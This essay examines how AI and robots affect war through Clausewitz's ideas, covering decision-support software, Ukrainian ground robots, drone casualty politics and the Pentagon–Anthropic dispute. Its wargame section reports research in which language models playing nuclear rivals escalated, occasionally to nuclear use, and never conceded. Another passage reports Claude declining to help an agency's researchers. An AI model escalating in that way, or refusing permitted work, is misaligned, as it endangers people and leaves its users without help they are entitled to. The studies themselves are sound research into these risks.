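A government may be more likely to believe a machine's warning that an attack is coming than to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller distinguish two ways in which AI could affect a decision to go to war. In *automated self-defence*, a system calculates and carries out an action that amounts to going to war. The boats might do this, and so might software that retaliates against a cyber attack. In *decision support*, a system offers predictions or recommendations, and people remain "the final arbiters" of whether and when to fight.

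Automated self-defence mostly threatens the decision to escalate, while decision-support software can affect the larger decision of whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller point out that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons and have rarely considered limits on software that advises governments about going to war. A defence ministry can use an ordinary language model for this advice, and outsiders would not know because the discussions are secret.

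Suppose a government has software that looks for signs that its neighbour is preparing to attack. It detects 95 per cent of real preparations, and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the weeks when nothing is happening. Real preparations take place in one week out of 500. Over 5,000 weeks, the software would detect nine or ten of the 10 real cases and give about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11 would be real, even though the software sounds accurate.

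If a president attacks first because of a false alarm, people have made every key decision, and the war has a political purpose, an enemy and plenty of uncertainty. By the removal standard, its nature is the same as any other war's, though it would be a catastrophe. A war can have a political purpose and still be unwise because it rests on a false belief. The American and British governments, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 after intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that it had weapons of mass destruction.

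Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will defer to such software because of automation bias, and because fluent language models appear to reason and judge. They also doubt that a government could properly justify a war if it could not explain the recommendation behind it. They see an added problem in the United States, where 18 intelligence organisations might each use their own systems and send the president conflicting assessments. But such disagreement could also prompt a president to ask for the evidence.

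They call more direct use of AI in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", but later acknowledge that their proposal "remains speculative". The second description fits their evidence better, because they cite reported tests of software that predicts attacks and the spread of AI in medicine, aviation and criminal justice, but no government that has gone to war on a machine's advice.

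The United States has repeatedly pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It made a joint commitment to human control with Britain and France in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller's examples do not include Russia. These promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they allow a leader to rely on a machine that recommends a launch.

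### What happened in the war games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, used to explore how people and machines might deter each other. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also used autonomy as an instrument of policy, changing how much they gave their systems to signal resolve, as a government might put its bombers on alert.

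Traditional deterrence has largely been about people trying to understand other people, but machines now add other pathways, according to RAND's summary, reposted by DefenceTalk. For example, a commander has to guess how the enemy's software will classify her ships, while her own software has to interpret what the enemy's commander is doing. Past attacks by autonomous systems on friendly or civilian targets may offer lessons, according to the summary, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are obvious cases to study. One game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

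The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found less reason for concern. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial of crisis games, held in early 2023, in which players were uncertain how far a rival great power had adopted AI. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. They still tended to combine several instruments of power, and CSIS expects diplomacy, economic coercion and influence campaigns to remain in use despite AI. The results do not contradict RAND's, because knowing that a rival has AI is different from watching fast machines act before you can stop them.

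In both sets of games, people made the strategic choices. Other researchers have given those choices to language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Some games began with an invasion or a cyber attack, and others with no conflict.

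All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons, citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. The researchers reported the base version of GPT-4 separately because it had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced all five models, but it raised the question of whether better models would be more careful.

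Kenneth Payne tested that with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time, announcing an intention and then taking an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

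The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the 7 per cent for Gemini is one case and the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but GPT-5.2 reached it only by accident, because Payne had programmed the game with a small chance of replacing a player's action with a more escalatory one. In one of the two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. The game disclosed an accident only to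 the player whose action it had replaced. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games.

De Roucy-Rochegonde reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, which is higher than any figure in that column of the table. Her figure and the table can both be right if hers counts every game in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for testing, because a model that seems restrained when it has plenty of time may not be restrained in a crisis with a very short deadline, such as a launch-on-warning decision.

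Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions.

The models' refusal to concede is the most relevant result for the reply from policy. The models took their aims from Payne's scenarios, which fits the view that machines pursue purposes people supply. But Clausewitz also thought that a government should give up its aim once the effort exceeds the aim's value. Software that can pursue an aim but never abandon it would be a poor instrument of policy, even if a person had set the aim.

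The tournament does not show that a model with real weapons would behave the same way, or that a president would follow its advice. The models were playing roles, and Payne had described one of the two leaders to them as tolerant of risk. Every game produced a winner, whereas governments often end a crisis on terms that both sides can present as a success. No people played the same scenarios, so the tournament also does not show that the models were more warlike than human players would have been. But Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

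Researchers also don't know why models escalate. The models may be imitating stories about war, responding to the rules of the game, or reasoning badly about an opponent. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute, and their answer to the title's question is "We Don't Know". Until researchers find the cause, they can't reliably use these simulations to predict a war, but the results are a good reason to test a model before taking its advice in a crisis.

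### Who controls the means

War can be an instrument of policy only if a government controls its weapons and software. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was about whether a supplier may limit what a government does with its product. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so four days later, on 3 March 2026.

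The Pentagon argued that the restrictions made Claude unreliable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic said would have broken Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and an army has good reason to want to know before a battle what its equipment will do.

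Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy, and that the company had shown no hostile intent. It also pointed out that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Seventeen former national security officials later supported Anthropic, arguing that the government had made its decision first and found reasons for it afterwards. They warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation.

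Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it does not require a hostile motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Anthropic was designated for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts.

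On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

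De Roucy-Rochegonde made her claim of a de facto veto before these rulings. It is accurate if it refers to the two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused, but misleading if it suggests that the company could stop the United States from using force. The United States began bombing Iran the day after Hegseth announced the designation, using Maven and, through it, Claude. Anthropic also could not have prevented the Pentagon from buying another company's model or planning the strikes without one.

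A supplier would come closer to a real veto if its model refused an order during a battle. The court majority in Washington concluded that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The company would have decided beforehand what the machine would not do, and an officer would discover that decision when she needed help. There is little evidence of this danger so far. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

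The danger also depends on whether an army can switch suppliers. Erskine and Miller argue that reliance on private AI companies is beginning to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. If several suppliers compete, a government that dislikes one company's conditions can go to another. If only one company had a system that an army could not fight without, that company could bargain over which wars to support. The former officials' brief notes that the Pentagon remains interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model because of its advanced cyber capabilities. Even a government that has won in court may therefore find a supplier hard to replace.

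## Danger and hatred when machines do the fighting

A robot cannot hate an enemy and has no life to lose. If robots replaced soldiers, hatred and mortal danger might disappear from the battlefield, even if governments kept firm control of their weapons. That would change the nature of war only if hatred or danger is essential to war, and Clausewitz gave a fairly clear answer about hatred.

Clausewitz distinguished hostile feeling, such as hatred or a wish for revenge, from hostile intention, the aim of making an enemy give way. A pilot who bombs a bridge under orders has the intention, perhaps without the feeling. Clausewitz based his definition of war on intention because it is always present when people fight, while hatred often isn't. By that definition, robots can fight a war without hating anyone, as long as somebody behind them has the intention.

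He did not expect war to lose its passion, however. If it did, he wrote, governments could compare the strength of their armies, work out who would win and settle on those terms instead of fighting, in "a kind of war by algebra". Some theorists had begun to think this way before the wars of his own time proved them wrong.

Later in *On War* he explained where the passion comes from. Opposing soldiers seldom hate each other personally, but hatred between their nations often takes the place of personal hatred. Even without national hatred, fighting stirs up hostility, because people who suffer violence want revenge, more on whoever carried it out than on whoever ordered it. A robot's lack of feeling does not reduce the anger of someone whose brother it kills. He cannot take revenge on the robot in any satisfying way, so his anger will probably turn to its operator or to the country that sent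 it.

### Whether fighting needs mutual risk

Martin van Creveld thought danger was essential to war. In *The Transformation of War* (1991), he argued that war begins when the killers risk their own lives, not when the killing starts. An executioner kills for the state with legal authority, but nobody calls an execution a war, because the condemned man cannot hit back. De Roucy-Rochegonde finds a similar idea in Hegel, who thought that weapons express what combatants are only when both sides face them. She infers that understanding a weapon requires being its target as well as using it. On this view, a war in which no soldier is at risk lacks something essential.

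NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 is a difficult case for van Creveld. It lasted 78 days, and no NATO airman died from enemy fire. He could reply that the crews still ran a risk, since Yugoslav gunners shot down two aircraft, though rescuers recovered both pilots. But suppose NATO had made the same demands and flown the same missions with drones. Yugoslavia would still have resisted by hiding its tanks, firing at the aircraft and refusing to give in, and it would be odd to say that this was no longer a war because no pilots were aboard. Resistance seems to separate war from execution, which a condemned man can do nothing to frustrate, and endangering the attacker is only one way to resist.

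Mutual risk is more persuasive as a condition for justified killing than as a condition for war. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong because each side puts the other in danger. If one side is safe, he thought, its killing starts to resemble police work and needs a similar justification. His argument supports stricter rules when only one side is at risk, but the fighting could still be war.

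Hannah Arendt's fear of robot armies, in *On Violence* (1970), concerned a ruler's own people more than the enemy. She defined power as people's ability to act together, and violence as the use of instruments to multiply strength. Robot soldiers would not have changed sides as the tsar's soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917. Those soldiers had rifles, but they joined the crowds that their officers had ordered them to shoot at, and the tsar fell within days.

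Her warning fits autonomous weapons much better than remotely controlled ones. A drone pilot in a bunker is out of danger but can still refuse to fire on a crowd. An army can therefore remove its soldiers from danger while leaving every decision to them, as Ukraine appears to have done in its best-known robot attack.

### A position taken without infantry

President Zelensky announced the capture on 13 April 2026 in *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace*, a speech for the holiday of Ukraine's arms makers (President of Ukraine, 2026). He said that ground robots and drones alone had taken an enemy position, that the Russians in it had surrendered, and that Ukraine had lost nobody. He did not say where or when it happened, or name the unit.

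Two days later Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had carried out the operation in the summer of 2025. According to an AFP report, published by TAG24 as *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, infantry had twice failed to take the position, with loss of life. The brigade then sent four remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. Varenikova's *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* describes a video in which a drone drops a bomb to help clear the way and one vehicle drives in and blows itself up. By the brigade's account, a second vehicle then drove up to the bunker and stopped at the entrance. The Russians inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and two walked out and were taken prisoner.

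People therefore made all the important decisions in this attack, including not to detonate the second vehicle. Such human control is typical of ground robots in the war. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that operators still control most of them remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that their autonomy is mostly limited to tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

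The evidence that the brigade took prisoners this way is reasonably good, since there is a video and the brigade reported the attack at the time. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) covered it on 9 July. But nearly every detail comes from the brigade itself. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the attack, told CNN that the position fell "without a single shot being fired" (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *'Robots don't bleed'*). The attack used bombs and exploding vehicles, so his statement is true only if those don't count as shots.

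The claim to be first is weaker. Another Ukrainian unit, the Khartiia Brigade, had announced an assault using only ground robots and drones near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. 404 Media suggested in *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* that Zelensky might have meant a Khartiia operation, although there was no report of prisoners from it. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* places the first surrender to a ground robot later, near Lyman in January. In The Moscow Times's *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), experts said the announcement was mainly publicity, and one thought the position was probably small.

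The robots also could not hold the ground they had taken. Varenikova writes that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, so soldiers have to follow and hold the trench, or at least change the batteries. Hubina likewise quotes the brigade as saying that its forces had secured the ground.

Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each mission had saved a life. Most of the missions deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. Soldiers doing the same work would have survived many of those trips, so the number of lives saved must be much smaller, though it could still be large.

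Meanwhile the war has continued to kill soldiers in enormous numbers. By 23 October 2026, the Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service had confirmed the names of 282,993 Russian dead (The Kyiv Independent, *Almost 283,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*, 2026). A month later Mediazona used leaked government data to estimate the total, including missing men whom nobody had registered as dead. *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (Farrell, 2026) puts that estimate at about 700,000, and *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (Meduza, 2026) puts it slightly higher. Even 700,000 deaths would average more than 400 a day since the invasion.

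Ukraine's losses are smaller but still very heavy. The Kyiv Independent cites a July 2026 CSIS estimate of 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian casualties, including the wounded. The war with the most drones in history is therefore also one of the deadliest for soldiers since 1945. According to RAND, Ukraine turned to robots because it was running short of people.

### Three kinds of war without soldiers at risk

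The claim that war needs danger is easier to judge if we imagine removing the danger completely.

Suppose two states send robots to fight over an uninhabited island. One side's robots destroy the other's, nobody gets hurt, and the losing state gives up the island. Whether this is war depends on why it gives up. If the winner's robots could now cross the water and attack the loser's cities, the loser is yielding to force, as a state might after losing its fleet. Clausewitz compared battle to cash payment in a business that runs mostly on credit, where payment may be rare but everyone knows it can fall due. A battle between robots can settle a dispute in a war because violence against people may follow. If both states had ruled out such violence, the loser could refuse to give up the island, and the battle would be an expensive game whose result held only as long as the loser accepted it.

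A reported attack near Lyman in late October 2026 may be the closest real example of machines fighting machines. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports Russian claims that 28 Ukrainian ground robots, most carrying grenade launchers, advanced on Russian positions and that small drones destroyed them. Ukraine had not confirmed this by 6 November, and it is unclear whether infantry took part. If the account is right, possibly nobody died, but the attack was still part of the war because the robots were advancing to kill the soldiers in those positions.

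Van Creveld's objection is more serious when robots attack people. In February 2026, Russian soldiers in Kupiansk were using a school with thick walls as an ammunition store and drone base. Varenikova reports that Ukrainian operators, working from a city far from the front, sent in robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows, and two others blew up in or beside the building. The school collapsed on at least nine soldiers, and an aerial drone killed another who crawled out.

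The operators in that attack ran almost no risk, but it was plainly an act of war. The men in the school had weapons, and their army could strike back elsewhere, including at the city where the operators sat. It would be harder to call it war if robots attacked people who could not strike back at the attacker. Even then, if the victims shot at the machines, hid from them or refused the attacker's demands, two wills would still be opposed. It would be a massacre if the victims had surrendered or had no means of resisting.

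Remote control also gave the operators a choice that frightened infantry may feel they don't have. Soldiers at the entrance of a bunker might throw in a grenade because the men inside could shoot them. At the position in the Kharkiv region, an operator could stop a robot at the door and wait. Safety gives operators more time to show mercy, but the death of the last man at Kupiansk shows that they don't always do so.

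"A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, depicts a war with simulated weapons and real deaths, the reverse of the usual picture of robot war. Two planets, Eminiar VII and Vendikar, have been at war for 500 years. Computers simulate each attack and calculate who would have died, and those people have 24 hours to report to disintegration chambers. Millions die but the buildings are undamaged, and the leaders defend the system by arguing that their civilisation survives. If either planet fails to kill the people counted as dead, the other may launch real missiles.

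This is close to Clausewitz's war by algebra, with deaths added to give the numbers real consequences. The two planets call it a war, and it has organised killing, governments and an old enmity. But neither side uses force to make the other give way. Each kills its own citizens, and a successful attack weakens the enemy's ability to resist only through the loss of those people. The threat of real missiles only keeps both sides in the arrangement. That makes it more like a truce with a terrible death toll than a war, even though far more people die than in the battle for the island. The number of deaths is therefore a poor test of whether something is war.

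Captain Kirk destroys the computers, which forces the planets to choose between real war and negotiation. He argues that the planets had made war so clean that they had no reason to end it. Researchers have tested a milder form of this political claim.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In the 1970s the political scientist John Mueller compared opinion polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Support for each war fell by about 15 percentage points whenever American casualties increased tenfold. On that pattern, if robots cut casualties from 10,000 to 1,000, support would be about 15 points higher. But casualties accumulated as the wars went on, so the polls cannot fully separate the effect of casualties from impatience with a long war.

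Survey experiments avoid that problem by giving similar groups of people different descriptions of an operation. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke asked Americans about hypothetical uses of force, varying the means, such as drones or ground troops. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), they report more support for drone strikes than for sending troops. This supports the idea that lower risk to troops makes the public more willing to back force, but strikes by crewed aircraft also avoid sending ground troops, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the pilot.

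Support for drones is also conditional. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016) showed Americans different criticisms of drone strikes. Criticism based on international law, including the protection of civilians, reduced support more than the criticism that the strikes did not work. So people who expect no losses on their own side may still care about deaths on the other. All these participants answered questions about hypothetical strikes or distant campaigns, at no risk to themselves.

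Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) examines what happens after a government has sent its drones. National security professionals played through the same crisis in separate groups. In some games the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft, and in others a drone. Groups that lost a crew tended to escalate, while groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint because they had less to avenge and were under less pressure to respond. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". A separate survey experiment supported the result.

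A real crisis went much the same way in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said that the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. He may have had other reasons too, but presidents rarely say so directly that the lack of a crew affected their decision to retaliate.

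These findings suggest that drones may make governments more willing to start an operation but slower to escalate after a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government flies 10 crewed missions a year over a rival, that the rival shoots down 2 per cent of them, and that the government retaliates for half of the losses. That is an average of one retaliation every ten years (10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year). If the government switches to drones, flies 100 missions a year and retaliates for only 5 per cent of losses, the result is the same (100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1). In this example, drones reduce the danger of retaliation only if the number of missions rises less than tenfold. A wargame that begins with a shootdown cannot measure how many extra missions a government would fly.

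Lin-Greenberg's result also depends on everyone treating the drone as just a machine. If a drone crashes into a market or kills a general, the victims' country has deaths to avenge.

### The public and its army

Hoffman predicts that robots will lead to more "cabinet wars", small wars over minor interests that governments begin because the political risk seems low. Such wars could also last longer, because few families would have a son or daughter in danger. He expects that the public would feel less connected to its government's wars and to its armed forces, whose standing rests partly on the risks they take. He adds that people might come to see any deployment of human soldiers as a failure of policy, which would restrain governments in wars that robots could not fight alone.

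Hoffman argues for these effects but does not test them. The surveys give some support to his claim that robots make war easier to start. The best evidence that low risk makes war easier to continue may come from Libya in 2011. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days, or 90 with an extension, unless Congress approves them. As the limit approached, the Obama administration argued that its air operations were not hostilities, partly because no American troops were on the ground and there was little danger of American casualties. The House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but also declined to cut off its funding. Many of the aircraft had crews, so the argument had little to do with autonomy, but it would be even easier to make for a force of robots.

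There is less evidence that robots will loosen the tie between a people and its army. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European states followed after the Cold War, so most families in those countries had no one in uniform long before armed drones were common. Robots are also a long way from replacing all soldiers. De Roucy-Rochegonde cites a forecast by General Milley that robots would make up 25 to 30 per cent of American forces by 2039.

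If Hoffman is right, though, the change would be large by the degree standard. Clausewitz thought mass conscription had changed the nature of war by bringing the people into it, with their hatred and their willingness to make sacrifices. Robots could partly reverse this by allowing a government to fight without asking its people for anything except taxes. Robots do not have this effect everywhere. Ukraine has automated quickly, but its people have been deeply involved in the war because the country is fighting for its survival. Hoffman's prediction is about wars of choice far from home.

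The usual reply is that civilians and territory would remain at stake even if soldiers did not. Civilian casualties in Ukraine support this. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) gives the United Nations' count since February 2022 as 17,994 civilians killed and 57,854 wounded. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that October 2026 had the most civilian deaths and injuries of any October in the war, 95 per cent more than a year earlier. Missiles and long-range drones caused more than half of these casualties, and short-range drones about a fifth. None of these weapons carries a crew, which suggests that removing soldiers from weapons does little to protect civilians.

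The reply is convincing as long as the fighting takes place where people live, and it shows that robots would not remove danger or hatred from war as a whole. It is less reassuring about a country that sends robots abroad and has little to fear at home. Mattis worried that people would become spectators of an automatic war, but in this case only one side could watch safely. Its people might hardly notice a campaign that gave the other side strong reasons for revenge, and its leaders might then badly misjudge how long the enemy would keep fighting.

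## Uncertainty, the commander's judgment and machines that make strategy

A camera cannot show how long an enemy will keep fighting, and the enemy may not know either. Clausewitz wrote that a fog of uncertainty hides three-quarters of what a commander has to act on. Machines that removed this uncertainty would reduce the need for a commander's talent, and machines that made strategy might eliminate that need.

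### Friction and the quick eye

Clausewitz compared fighting to walking through water, which makes easy movements hard. He described the effect of friction as "movement in a hindering medium", a phrase quoted in an essay in War on the Rocks. Each thing an army has to do is simple, but the people doing it may be late, lost, tired or frightened.

Small delays add up. Suppose an attack needs 20 units to reach their starting positions on time, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 20 will be on time is only 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20).

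Clausewitz used the term *military genius* for the ability to act well despite this. Part of it is *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, which he described as "the quick recognition of a truth that the mind would ordinarily miss". For example, a general might hear that the guns on his left have gone quiet, look at the road behind the enemy's hill, and realise that the enemy is leaving before any scout has reported it. He also needs the determination to act on that conclusion when the next three reports contradict it. Hoffman notes that Clausewitz thought study could develop the talent, but valued combat experience most.

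Clausewitz distrusted substitutes for this talent. De Roucy-Rochegonde recalls Clausewitz's warning against any method that produces ready-made campaign plans, as if from a machine. Clausewitz was attacking theorists such as Heinrich von Bülow, who tried to derive a sound campaign from the angle between an army's target and its supply bases. Bülow's geometry ignored the enemy's reactions. A program that has learned from millions of practice battles against a reacting opponent takes them into account, so Clausewitz's warning does little to settle whether AI could be such a substitute.

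According to Hoffman, Robert Work predicted that learning machines would give "more and more commanders coup d'oeil", the gift for guessing well. Hoffman calls the result "cyber d'oeil". But a screen that shows every enemy tank mostly saves the commander from having to guess, and she would still need coup d'oeil for whatever the screen doesn't show.

### Whether machines remove uncertainty or move it

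Hoffman expects machines to reduce the errors that come from fatigue and fear in small units. The effect could be large. If software and robots raised each unit's chance of arriving on time from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of 20 units all arriving on time would rise from 36 to 82 per cent.

He also expects new sources of friction. Machines break down, algorithms get worse as conditions change, and a system that learns may learn something its commander did not intend. Suppose each of the 20 units now also needs a working data link, and each link is 99 per cent reliable. The chance that everything works falls from 82 to 67 per cent. This is still far better than 36 per cent, but links can also fail together. One good jammer could stop all 20 units, whereas the soldiers in an army seldom all tire at once.

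An enemy can create uncertainty on purpose. Hoffman warns that leaders will miscalculate if someone has tampered with their databases, and that merely suspecting tampering can make them distrust their own command systems. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US Naval War College's journal, concludes that new sensors, networks and computers reduce some kinds of friction, increase others and may add new ones.

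Accurate information can also make decisions harder. *Más información, menos decisión* (2025), from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, disputes the idea that AI speeds up decisions in a crisis, because it may give leaders more information than they can handle. In *War and Technology*, the historian Hew Strachan (2026) writes that too much information and too many alternatives could leave a commander undecided.

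Strachan also points out that the new sensors are worse than their advocates claim. Pilots of small attack drones can't see through mist and rain, and thermal cameras don't help them identify people more than about a kilometre away in the dark.

Better communications can also move decisions up to political leaders, so technology does not always take decisions away from people. President Obama watched the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as it happened, and President Trump watched the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Strachan thinks politicians have never had more opportunity to make tactical decisions themselves, though he doubts that all of them know enough to do it well.

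Barry Watts, an American defence analyst and former Air Force officer, makes the fullest argument that uncertainty will survive any technology. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), he asked whether technology could overcome friction or only affect it at the margins, and he gave three main reasons for expecting it to last. First, knowledge in a war is scattered among many people, who can't put all of it into words. Second, humans evolved with limited powers of attention and reasoning. Third, war is *nonlinear*, meaning that a tiny difference at the start can produce a huge difference later.

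Nonlinearity makes perfect knowledge impossible. Any description of a battle differs slightly from the battle, and the difference grows. Suppose a forecast starts with a 1 per cent error about the enemy's strength, and the error doubles every hour as the two sides react to each other. After six hours the error is 64 per cent and the forecast is useless. With sensors a thousand times more accurate, the error reaches that size about ten hours later, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

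This shows that some uncertainty must remain, but not how much. Ten extra hours of good forecasting could win a battle. Many things that matter in war, such as how much fuel a truck uses, also lack this nonlinearity. Watts's argument from evolution is about human minds, so it is weaker if machines do more of the thinking.

### Cheaper prediction and more valuable judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. They treat machine learning as an inexpensive way to make predictions, by which they mean using available information to fill in missing information. In this sense, a program predicts when it labels a blurred shape as a tank as well as when it forecasts tomorrow's weather.

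When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of a baker whose cheap bread increases demand for butter and jam. Data and judgment go with prediction in the same way. Economists define judgment as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Software can give the probability of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike carrying it.

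For Goldfarb and Lindsay, what an army can safely automate therefore depends on the quality of its data and the clarity of its aims:

| | Clear, agreed aims | Disputed or changing aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | Machines predict, people decide |
| **Poor data** | Automation is tempting but premature | People decide |

The combination of clear aims and poor data is the most dangerous, because an army that knows exactly what it wants may not notice how poor its machines' data is. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado is an example. Everyone agreed that the battery should destroy incoming missiles, but it could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with the data it had.

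Lindsay's 2023 article goes into more detail, using eight conditions for successful automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The table applies them to two invented tasks. In one, software decides which army trucks should get a new fuel pump before the old one fails. In the other, it decides whether to storm a town where 2,000 enemy soldiers are surrounded.

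| Condition | Fuel pumps | Surrounded town |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Age, heat and load; the pump fails or doesn't | Nobody is sure which facts matter |
| Many past examples exist | Thousands of pumps | A few sieges, all different |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Yes, within weeks | The goal may change during the siege |
| No long reasoning from general knowledge | Very little | History, politics, the enemy commander's character |
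| Nobody needs an explanation | Usually true | A government or a court may ask |
| Errors are tolerable | A wasted pump | Hundreds of deaths |
| The problem changes slowly | Pumps wear out steadily | The enemy adapts |
| No physical skill is needed | Only for fitting the pump | Soldiers have to take the town |

Suppose a new pump costs $500 and a breakdown costs $5,000. The army should then replace any pump with more than a 10 per cent chance of failing. Once an officer has approved those two figures, the software can order the parts by itself.

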